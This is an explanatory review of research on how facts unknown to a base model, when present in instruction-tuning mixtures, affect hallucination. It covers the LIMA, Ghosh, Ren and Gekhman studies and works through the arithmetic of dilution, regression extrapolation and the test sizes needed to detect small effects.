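# Unknown facts in large instruction-tuning mixtures and their effect on hallucination

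## Unknown facts in instruction data and what dilution would mean

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which writes fluently and holds many facts but is awkward to use. Goldberg (2023) writes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model given a question may answer it, produce a string of further questions, or remark that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in ordinary prose.

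The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the base model, still with next-token prediction, on pairs of an instruction and a target response. The full set of pairs is called the instruction mixture, and developers hope the model will learn to respond to instructions outside it too. The mixture may include summaries, translations, code, stories and answers to factual questions, some written by people and some by other language models.

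A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights, without a document in the prompt. A factual hallucination is a generated claim that contradicts real-world facts or is not supported by them.

Much of an instruction mixture requires little parametric knowledge. Goldberg distinguishes requests that supply a text to work from, requests for something creative, and requests that seek knowledge, such as a question about the common causes of flu. Unknown facts are mainly a problem in knowledge-seeking requests, but other requests can also depend on stored knowledge. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, point out that even writing a haiku requires knowing that the form has three lines and a fixed syllable count.

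### A correct answer that the model could not have given

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give an example of a training question whose answer the base model lacks. The question is "Where is Benedict located?" and the target answer is "Hubbard County". Answers from PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The target is correct, so a human annotator with a reference book would have no reason to reject it. But training on it pushes the model to respond with a specific, confident place name when its weights held no such answer.

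Whether a fact is "unknown" therefore depends on the base model, and researchers have to test for it. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 170 answers per question and called a fact unknown if none of them was right. Becker and colleagues split longer responses into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and counted a claim as known only if the base model could recall it under several differently worded questions. A fact that a model gets right once in 170 attempts is known by the first test and very probably unknown by the second. Datasets reported as "20% unknown" in two different studies may therefore be quite different.

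### The conjecture

The worry predates the experiments. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, put it as a general point about behaviour cloning, which means training a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did. The trouble comes when the demonstrator knows something that the system does not. Let x be the response and h the missing piece of information. The demonstrator had h in hand and wrote accordingly. The model has only its prior beliefs about what h might be, so the best imitation it can manage is an average over the possibilities:

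P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling a response from this average is equivalent to drawing one value of h at random, weighted by how plausible it seemed beforehand, and then writing exactly as someone who had observed that value would. In the Benedict case, the model draws a likely-sounding American place and states it as fact. Gao stresses that this failure is silent, since nothing in the output marks the place as a guess. When the demonstrator instead knows less than the model, a model that imitates the demonstrator will ask for information it does not need or give a worse answer than it could.

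Gao's argument also applies to pre-training, since human text itself consists of demonstrations, and he held that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already showed the problem. His argument therefore implies that instruction tuning adds to the base model's existing tendency to guess confidently.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to tuning data in a 2023 talk. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he described the base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on that graph and outputs text. If a tuning question is about the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. If the question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks the film, the model learns to give a title anyway. People who write tuning data usually cannot tell whether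 the model already has the fact they are adding. Zhou and colleagues also concluded from LIMA, a model they tuned on only 1,000 examples, that tuning mainly shapes how a model responds, while the facts come from pre-training.

Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes the data. The usual example at the time was Alpaca, a small open model tuned on the output of a larger OpenAI model. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT Data Poisons Open Source Models* suggested that such a dataset might contain thousands of examples that train the smaller model to answer questions when it doesn't know the answers.

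Goldberg gives the fullest written version of the argument, which he credits to Schulman's talk. Suppose the tuning data contains a question with its correct answer. If the model has already learned the answer, training strengthens a useful link between being asked a question and recalling the answer. If it hasn't, it may memorise this particular pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise from the pair, and the only general lesson available is to produce an answer of the right form whether or not it has learned any facts to support it.

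The conjecture depends on unknown examples changing how the model handles questions it has never seen. Early statements of the conjecture include no estimate of how many unknown examples this takes, or of what happens when they are mixed with far more examples that reward recall or don't involve it.

Readers objected almost at once in the comments under Goldberg's post. One asked why a model should learn to "lie" from true answers, but a true answer does not help if the model has no way to arrive at it. Another argued that when training updates all of a model's weights, it may store the new fact, as pre-training does. That is a fair challenge, and only an experiment can answer it. A third cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, whose results, by the commenter's reading, showed models hallucinating less after supervised tuning than before it. That result would not refute the conjecture, because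 instruction tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if the unknown facts in the data increase it. Testing the conjecture requires comparing two tuned models whose data differ in their unknown facts.

Another proposed mechanism is interference, in which new facts disturb the stored representations of similar old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the harm to it. The mechanism affects what to expect from dilution. If the harm comes from a learned habit of guessing, examples that reward recall might counteract it. If it comes from interference, the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones should matter more than their share of the mixture.

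### Four quantities behind one percentage

In a hypothetical mixture of 100,000 examples, 2,000 ask for facts that the base model lacks, all of them within a medical subset of 2,500 examples. Four different numbers describe the unknown facts in this mixture.

The mixture contains 2,000 unknown examples, which is 2% of all 100,000 examples and 80% of the 2,500 in the medical subset. With three training passes, or epochs, the model is trained on each unknown example three times, for a total of 6,000 exposures.

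An overall share of 2% unknown examples can sound negligible even when most of the examples in one task are unknown. If all 2,000 unknown examples in a mixture of 100,000 are among its 2,500 medical questions, the model could not have recalled the answers to four in five of those questions. A model that can tell a medical question from a request for Python code could then learn to guess about medicine and go on recalling everywhere else. If the same 2,000 examples were spread evenly over forty tasks of 2,500 examples each, the overall share would still be 2%, but each task would contain only 50 of them, which is 2% of its examples.

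In real data, the share of unknown claims depends on which claims are counted. Becker and colleagues examined the opening exchanges of English conversations in Open Assistant, a crowd-written instruction set, and tested the claims in the responses against Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model from Alibaba. Of the claims that depended on stored knowledge, 79.4% were known and about a fifth were unknown. Unknown claims made up only 12 or 13% of all claims, including those that required no stored knowledge. The set has only 3,468 examples, which Becker and colleagues call small compared with contemporary instruction mixtures, and they say larger ones still need testing.

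The number of passes is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 translation and coding examples to the invented mixture, none containing an unknown fact. The overall share of unknown examples drops from 2% to 1%. If training still runs for three epochs, the model still trains on each unknown medical example three times, and the total remains 6,000 encounters. With batches of 100 examples, the average number of unknown examples per batch falls from two to one, but the number of batches doubles. The concentration in the medical subset stays at 80%.

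The outcome changes if the developer fixes the number of training steps instead. Three passes over the original mixture take 3,000 steps at that batch size, but in 3,000 steps on the enlarged mixture, the model sees each unknown example only 1.5 times on average. If hallucination then falls, the extra data may have counteracted the unknown facts, or the model may just have trained on them less. Readers need the training schedule as well as the mixing ratio to distinguish these explanations.

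Exposure matters because a model does not reproduce a new answer after seeing it only once. A model has fitted a fact when it reproduces the target answer. Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data peaks, which can happen before the model has fitted most of the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues, who varied the share of unknown facts in short question answering, caution that this safeguard may work less well over many tasks with different best stopping points. For example, if a coding task still benefits from a third epoch, training on the medical examples could continue long past their best stopping point.

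### Three operations that go by the name of dilution

Dilution here means that unknown facts do less harm when other data is added to them or replaces them. Researchers and developers can lower the unknown share in several ways, three of which are easy to confuse. The table applies each of the three to the invented mixture, in amounts that cut the overall unknown share from 2% to 1%. Every row assumes three epochs of training.

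| Mixture | Total examples | Unknown examples | Overall share | Concentration in medicine | Encounters with unknown examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 80% | 6,000 |
| Replace 1,000 unknown medical examples with known ones | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 3,000 |
| Add 100,000 known medical facts | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% | about 2% | 6,000 |
| Add 100,000 examples of unrelated tasks | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 80% | 6,000 |

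Replacement changes the most at once because it both removes unknown facts and adds known ones, so an improvement could come from either. It keeps the size of the dataset fixed, which also keeps the amount of training constant. But it provides little evidence about whether a given set of unknown facts becomes less harmful in a larger dataset, because the set itself has shrunk.

Adding known facts keeps every unknown example in the data but adds others that reward recall. On Goldberg's account, this should be the most promising kind of data to add, since the model now sees many medical questions it can answer from what it already knows. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find those facts and check that the base model knows them, and few developers would assemble 100,000 of them to offset 2,000 unknown ones.

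Developers add unrelated tasks by default when they build a general-purpose mixture. This gives the lowest overall share of unknown facts with the least effort, but there is less reason to expect it to help than either of the other two operations. Translation and coding examples offer no practice in recalling medical facts, and they do not change the proportion of medical questions that are unanswerable. They might still help indirectly, for instance if training on varied tasks keeps the weights closer to their pre-trained state, or they might not affect medical answers at all. Results from the other two operations cannot show which is true.

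Examples from unrelated tasks usually contain facts too, and some of these may be unknown facts. A summary can include background that the source text left out, and a coding answer can depend on an obscure library function. Unless experimenters test the added examples against the base model, they will not know the share of unknown facts in the mixture, which is what the experiment is supposed to vary.

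In the best-known controlled study of the subject, Gekhman and colleagues kept the dataset at a fixed size and replaced known examples with unknown ones. They write in their limitations section that they did not test adding examples from diverse tasks, which would be closer to typical instruction tuning, because the additions might have introduced new facts that they could not control.

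## LIMA and the claim that instruction tuning teaches behaviour rather than knowledge

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published a year before Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, gave developers a reason not to worry much about the facts in an instruction mixture. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's facts and abilities come almost entirely from pre-training. Alignment, which in this experiment meant instruction tuning alone, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a recipe or an encyclopaedia entry. On this view, tuning only teaches it which of these styles to use with users, so a small set of examples should be enough.

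### A thousand examples and no check on facts

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights. Of the 1,000 tuning examples, 400 were answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 200 were wikiHow articles. Another 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200. They wanted varied prompts but a consistent voice in the responses, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters.

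Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model whose training also included reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the responses for helpfulness, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

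LIMA's results are good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant, but poor evidence about hallucination, because the raters judged overall preference or helpfulness and nobody counted false claims. One of the paper's sample conversations contains a factual error. LIMA first writes that Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon. A few turns later, in a story about the same landing, it has Buzz Aldrin step out "at precisely 10:56 p.m." with Armstrong behind him. The story is fiction, but LIMA had already given the correct order.

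### Why a few examples could still do harm

The hypothesis seems to imply that unknown facts are nearly harmless. If tuning hardly changes what a model knows, the model will not learn most of the new facts in the mixture and will keep answering from what it learned in pre-training. A few unknown facts among many thousands of examples would waste some training but do no other harm.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because "format" includes how long and specific an answer is and whether it ever admits doubt. A model can learn all of these without storing any new facts. A model trained on the Benedict question could fail to retain the answer, Hubbard County, and still learn to answer questions about places with a confident place name. Goldberg worried about this habit, and it is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

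The LIMA results give some reason to think that a few examples would be enough to teach a model to hallucinate. LIMA at first handled multi-turn conversations poorly, failing in 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations, less than 3% of the new total of 1,030 examples, and failures fell to 1 in 46 turns. If models can learn habits from so few examples, a low overall share of unknown facts is not reassuring in itself. However, those 30 conversations all demonstrated the same conspicuous behaviour, whereas unknown facts scattered over many tasks look much like known ones. The comparison fits better when the unknown facts are concentrated in one task.

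Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found signs of overclaiming in Llama-2-7B after tuning it on the LIMA examples. The model had learned to write long, detailed answers even where it had little knowledge, so it would start with correct statements and then pad them with invented ones. When the researchers instead tuned the model on versions of all 1,000 responses shortened by GPT-4, it hallucinated less, and its answers scored higher for factuality but had less depth. Shortening a response also removes claims, presumably including some unknown to the base model, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of unknown facts.

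### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Much of the same paper compares two ways of training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the setting Ghosh and colleagues used, B and A together have only 65,536.

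To measure how far each method moved a model from its pre-trained state, they fed the tuned model's responses to the base model one token at a time and checked how highly it ranked each next token. After LoRA, the base model mostly ranked the same tokens first, with the larger differences near the start of sentences. After full fine-tuning, the two models differed much more, and did so throughout.

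The answers also differed in factuality, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 for responses to 800 general prompts. Llama-2-7B scored 3.48 after LoRA training on 1,000 examples from Tulu V2, a mixture of open instruction sets. It scored 2.13 after full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 3.35 after full fine-tuning on the whole mixture of 326,000.

Four experts also traced hallucinated phrases back to the tuning data. They attributed 87% of 1,000 phrases to a training example about a similar concept under full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% of 500 under LoRA. For example, when asked about the longest and shortest English words, one model drew on examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but the experts identified them by reading, and nobody retrained the models without the suspect examples. If the links are causal, the harm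 depends on which examples resemble the user's question, and adding unrelated tasks to the mixture might do little to reduce it.

The comparison may make full fine-tuning look worse than it needed to, because the researchers used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods. That rate was five times the initial rate used for LIMA. LoRA does not guarantee safety either. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as LoRA training included more new facts.

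Ghosh and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset, which bears more directly on large mixtures. These are the factuality scores of Llama-2-13B after full fine-tuning:

| Training examples | Alpaca | MedInstruct | Tulu V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 4.75 | 2.57 |
| 10,000 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 2.63 |
| 25,000 | 2.28 | 4.04 | 2.65 |
| 50,000 to 52,000 | 2.31 | 4.21 | 2.67 |
| 150,000 | – | – | 2.77 |
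| 326,000 | – | – | 3.33 |

MedInstruct is a medical dataset with its own medical test, so only the trend in that column is comparable with the others. (Its last entry also needs some caution: all five scores there are identical to those for the 70-billion-weight model, which looks like a copying error in one place or the other.)

Factuality tended to fall with more Alpaca or MedInstruct data and rose with more Tulu V2 data. If the smaller sets are random samples of the full mixture, the number of unknown facts grows with the size of the set but their share stays about the same, so dilution would not explain the rise. The Tulu V2 scores would then suggest that a varied mixture can contain many more unknown facts without making the model less factual overall. This is weak evidence at most, because nobody tested the examples against the base model, and a model might also score higher on factuality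 simply because it has become better at answering.

### What factual benchmarks can register

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported more positive results in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They tuned Llama-2-7B on several instruction sets and tested it on ARC and MMLU, which contain school and academic questions, on TruthfulQA, and on Winogrande, a test of common sense. The base model averaged 53.1% across the four benchmarks. Tuning on all of Alpaca raised this slightly, and tuning on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses raised it by about one point. Tuning on LIMA's examples raised it to 55.9%, and tuning on the 1,000 long Alpaca examples after GPT-3.5 had rewritten their responses raised it to 56.4%.

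Zhao and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning can improve factuality if developers choose the data carefully, though they cited earlier research in which models tuned to imitate ChatGPT did no better than their base models on benchmarks, and sometimes worse. The models Zhao and colleagues compared all started from the same base model, so they attributed the gains to better use of its existing knowledge rather than to newly learned facts.

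These benchmarks would detect very little of the hallucination found in long answers. All four are classification tasks, so the model only has to favour the right answer among those supplied. It never has to produce a name or a date, decide how much to say, or stop when its knowledge runs out. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended prompts, the model tuned on the longest Alpaca responses wrote about three times as much as the model tuned on all of Alpaca. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length and the same fraction were false in both models' answers, the first model would make about three times as many false claims per answer, with no reduction in its benchmark scores.

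Results for Alpaca show how much the choice of test can matter. In Ghosh and colleagues' open-ended test, Llama-2-7B scored 2.07 for factuality after full fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, against 3.42 with LoRA. The same dataset appeared mildly beneficial on the four benchmarks. The two groups used different training settings, so the test may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Training on answers the model would not have chosen

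Multiple-choice tests can still reveal damage when unknown facts make up much of the training data. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, took multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law and had each base model answer them after seeing a few worked examples. They then built three training sets of equal size for each model and subject:

- **Known answers:** questions that the base model had answered correctly.
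- **Unknown answers:** questions that it had got wrong, paired with the correct answers.
- **The model's own answers:** the same questions as in the unknown set, paired with the wrong answers that the model had given.

The researchers added general instructions to each set in equal proportion. If that means one to one, unknown facts made up about half of the second mixture and all of its subject questions.

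Ren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2 for three epochs. On held-out questions from the same source, models trained on answers they already knew were on average 11.3 percentage points more accurate than those trained on unknown answers. The gap was 14.6 points both on other questions in the same subject and on questions in different subjects. Even training on the model's own wrong answers beat training on correct unknown ones, by averages of 5 to 10 points. Ren and colleagues write that this held in every evaluation, but their results include 3 exceptions in 48 comparisons.

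In a follow-up, they put the knowledge needed for each unknown question into the prompt. Average accuracy rose by about 8 points for Llama-2-7B, 9 for Llama-2-13B and 4 for Mistral-7B. This suggests that much of the damage came from requiring the model to produce the answer from its weights alone.

The multiple-choice format allows another explanation, however. In the unknown set, the correct option is always one that the base model did not pick. A model could fit such data by learning to avoid the option it would otherwise choose, and it would then start getting familiar questions wrong. Mistral-7B scored 29% on history questions from MMLU after training on unknown history answers, compared with 68% after training on known answers. Guessing gives 25%. Learning to avoid its first choice could produce a score that low without much forgetting, and Ren and colleagues did not test for this. The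 effect could be much smaller on free-text questions, which offer no short list of alternatives to switch to.

The researchers also mixed the unknown set with the model's own wrong answers in different ratios, and accuracy was most often highest somewhere in between. This is not evidence that a few unknown facts do a model good, because in this design every unknown fact removed makes room for a false answer. (Gekhman and colleagues did find, in short question answering, that facts the model only half knows improve recall.)

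Ren and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning works best when it leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged. Across 96 tuned models, those whose answers stayed closer to the base model's tended to be more accurate. The correlation was fairly strong for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, between 0.56 and 0.87, but weak and not statistically significant for Llama-2-7B. Their conclusion is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but in the same experiments they found that unknown facts did large harm, even when general instructions were added. Because they never varied the amount of general instructions, the experiments cannot show whether those instructions reduced the harm, or whether ten times as many would have removed it.

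### Later tests of the hypothesis

Most of the experiments above used base models from 2023. Since then, the hypothesis has survived in a weaker form, which holds that pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge but that tuning does more than set its style.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and scored them on standard tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance kept improving as a power law in the number of examples, whereas the LIMA researchers had seen helpfulness ratings plateau. With suitable training, the models also became better at using new knowledge to answer questions that require several facts. The researchers called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". If tuning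 can add usable knowledge, a model may learn unknown facts from a large mixture and may also suffer whatever harm comes with learning them.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. The study isolated the shallow part of what a model gains from alignment, added only that part to the base model, and compared the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The shallow part accounted for much of the gain, especially in safety and toxicity, but not all of it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of the change is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

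Part of the dispute is about what the terms mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that neither "knowledge" nor "capabilities" had a precise definition, so critics could attack versions of the claim that its supporters might not hold. The paper restates the hypothesis using algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs a task. It then measures how complex mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following remain once a pre-trained model's weights are available, using three recent open models (SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3). A model could do well on any of these tasks and still invent facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthplace.

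## Varying the share of unknown facts in short question answering

The experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis do not show how the harm grows as unknown facts replace known ones. Gekhman and colleagues measured this in 2024 with a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and several later experiments use their design. The model is now old and the task is narrow, but using a narrow task let them control what the training data contained.

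The researchers used EntityQuestions, a public dataset of short questions made from entries in Wikidata, a structured database of facts. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the entry linking Paris to France through "located in" becomes the question "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France". Each training set had 6,142 questions about 12 relations. The main test had 10,481 new questions about the same relations, and the held-out test had 5,848 questions about 7 relations not used in training.

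The model had no documents to consult, and the training answers did not contain the test answers, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training. It always gave an answer, so a drop in test accuracy meant more false answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. They required an exact match with the target, so even a true answer could count as wrong. For example, Benedict is in Minnesota, but "Minnesota" would be marked wrong because the target is "Hubbard County".

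### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Before any tuning, the researchers sorted the questions with a procedure they called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They put each question to the base model in ten prompts, each beginning with a different small random set of worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model picks the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some less likely tokens. This produced 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones per question.

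| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
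| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Whether a fact is classed as weakly known or unknown depends partly on chance. If the model had a 1% chance of giving the right answer in each sample, and the samples were independent, it would still miss all 160 times in about one case in five. Some "unknown" facts may therefore be weakly encoded in the weights, but this cannot have helped the model much. When the researchers tuned models on one category at a time, none got more than about 3% of the unknown test questions right.

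Classifying the dataset took more than 15 million model responses, at 170 answers per question. The researchers gave this as one reason for studying only one model.

### Neutral at first, harmful later

In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the training set at 6,142 questions and varied the percentage that were unknown, filling the rest with facts from the three known categories. They compared the models at early stopping, which came after 5 to 10 epochs, and after 50 epochs, by which time each model reproduced every answer in its training set.

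Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, regardless of training length, and it fell more steeply with longer training. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

These drops could have come from training on fewer known facts, rather than from harm done by the unknown facts that replaced them. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown examples from each training set and trained a new model on the rest. A set with 25% unknown facts, for instance, shrank to three-quarters of its size.

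At early stopping, deleting the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy, although known facts would have been more useful in their place. After 50 epochs, models trained with the unknown facts did clearly worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone did not cause the damage.

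The difference arose because the model fitted known examples faster than unknown ones. At early stopping, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It had read the Benedict question several times by then, but it still could not reproduce most answers of that kind. The unknown facts described as "neutral" are therefore ones the model has largely failed to learn.

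Instruction tuning often runs for only a few epochs, which may limit this harm but doesn't rule it out. The number of epochs is a poor guide to how much a model has fitted, since a higher learning rate or a different model could reach the same fit in fewer epochs. Becker and colleagues later found harm in long answers after three epochs. Gekhman and colleagues recommend early stopping rather than a fixed number of training steps, but their evidence supports that advice for a single task with a single peak in performance.

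The harm also spread beyond the kinds of question in the training data. On the 7 held-out relations, accuracy again fell as the unknown share rose, and most of the damage came after the model had fitted the unknown facts. Training on unfamiliar places could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. These results suggest that a developer could not fully confine the problem to the topics that contain unknown facts.

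### The value of half-known facts

The researchers then trained models on a single SliCK category each, with the same number of examples. They also trained one model on a "natural" set, which contained the categories in the same proportions as EntityQuestions, with about a third of the facts unknown. The table shows percent accuracy on the whole test and on the test questions that the base model knew best.

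| Training facts | Whole test, early stopping | Whole test, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The last two columns are strong evidence that the model also failed on questions it would not otherwise have struggled with. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, it got more than four in ten of its best-known questions wrong, though the base model had answered those same questions correctly in all ten greedy attempts.

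Training on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy than training on highly known facts, mostly because the model became better at other maybe-known facts. At early stopping, it answered 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, against 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Perhaps the model gets practice in recall from facts it recalls only under some prompts, and has little to learn from facts it always recalls. A developer who kept only the facts a model was surest of would lose this benefit. Weakly known facts hurt performance after long training, even though the model could sometimes produce them, so filtering out only the strictly unknown facts would leave some harmful examples in the training data.

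Between early stopping and epoch 50, the model trained on the natural set lost 1.7 points, while the model trained only on unknown facts lost 11.7. If the loss were proportional to the share of unknown facts, the first model would have lost about 4 points, and more if the weakly known facts in its training set also did harm. The known facts in that set may have partly protected the model, or the harm may grow faster at high shares of unknown facts than at low ones. But this compares only two training sets, and the experiment was not designed to test either explanation.

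### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Deleting unknown examples removes questions that could teach a model to abstain. In a preliminary experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the half-unknown training set and replaced the answers to its unknown questions with "I don't know". They measured accuracy only on the test questions where the model did not abstain.

| Training set | Point in training | Test questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
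|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 100% | 43.0% |
| Original answers | 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% |
| Unknown answers relabelled | Early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% |
| Unknown answers relabelled | 50 epochs | 55.6% | 61.8% |

With relabelling, long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. The model still trained on the same questions for 50 epochs, so the harm depended on the answers it was trained to reproduce.

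The rise in accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% overstates the benefit, because the first figure covers all test questions and the second covers only those the model answered. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered shows that, at early stopping, the relabelled model answered about 36% of all test questions correctly, compared with 43% for the original model. Its false answers fell much further, from 57% of all questions to about 22%. For many uses, that reduction would outweigh the loss of correct answers, but the model also declined questions it could have answered correctly.

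### A formula for accuracy

To estimate how much each kind of fact mattered, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression. They recorded the test accuracy after every epoch for models trained on all the different mixtures, along with the number of known and unknown training examples that the model had fitted by then. For the 12 training relations, the result was

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 (K / |D|) − 8.3 (U / |D|)

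Here K is the number of fitted known examples, U is the number of fitted unknown examples, and |D| is the size of the training set. Accuracy is in percent. For the 7 held-out relations, the three coefficients were 36.2, 3.2 and −3.0. The regression explained 86% of the variation in accuracy on the training relations and 95% on the held-out ones. These percentages are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem, because accuracy measurements from successive epochs of the same run are bound to be similar.

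A real instruction mixture would probably have a much smaller unknown share than most of the sets in this experiment. The formula allows a rough extrapolation to such a case, though Gekhman and colleagues did not make one. Take a training set that consists entirely of known facts, all of them fitted. The predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3, or 44.2%. Now replace 5% of the set with unknown facts and train until the model has fitted those too:

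36.9 + (7.3 × 0.95) − (8.3 × 0.05) ≈ 43.4

Replacing known facts with unknown ones lowers the score by about 0.8 points. The same calculation gives a drop of about 0.3 points for the held-out relations. A little under half of the 0.8-point drop comes from losing known facts, and the rest comes from fitting unknown ones.

The straight line is too crude to support much confidence in a drop as small as 0.8 points. For a half-unknown set that the model has fully fitted, the line predicts 36.4% accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 38.8%. For a set of only unknown facts, it predicts 28.6%, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%. Both errors are several times larger than the 0.8-point drop. They also suggest that accuracy falls slowly at first and faster later, in which case the line overstates the drop caused by the first few percent of unknown facts.

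A more basic problem with using the formula to predict dilution is that |D| was 6,142 throughout the sweep. The formula divides by |D|, which seems to imply that adding more data makes each unknown fact less harmful. But dividing by a constant doesn't change how well a regression fits, so the same result could be written in raw counts, with each fitted unknown fact lowering accuracy by 8.3/6,142, or about 0.00135 points. Both versions give the same predictions for the data Gekhman and colleagues collected, but their predictions differ for every larger dataset.

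The estimated harm differs greatly depending on whether the share or the number of unknown facts matters. Suppose a model fitted all 2,000 unknown facts in the invented mixture of 100,000 examples from earlier. The loss would be 8.3 × 0.02, or about 0.17 points, if harm depends on their share, but about 2.7 points if it depends on their number. Neither figure is a forecast, since most of a real mixture would not be short factual questions. The fixed-size experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a fixed number of unknown facts in a growing mixture.

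### How many questions a test needs

An effect of less than a point is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher tunes one model on known facts and another on a set with 5% unknown facts, and finds no significant difference between them. Before attributing this to dilution, the researcher needs to know whether the test could have detected the expected harm.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs. For two models that answer separate sets of questions, each answer being simply right or wrong, it becomes

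n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

The two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and δ is the difference between them. The z terms depend on the acceptable risks of error. With a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, they add up to 2.8. For the predicted accuracies of 44.2% and 43.4%, whose unrounded difference is 0.78 points, the formula gives roughly 63,000 questions per model. Detecting the 0.3-point difference on held-out relations would take about 390,000.

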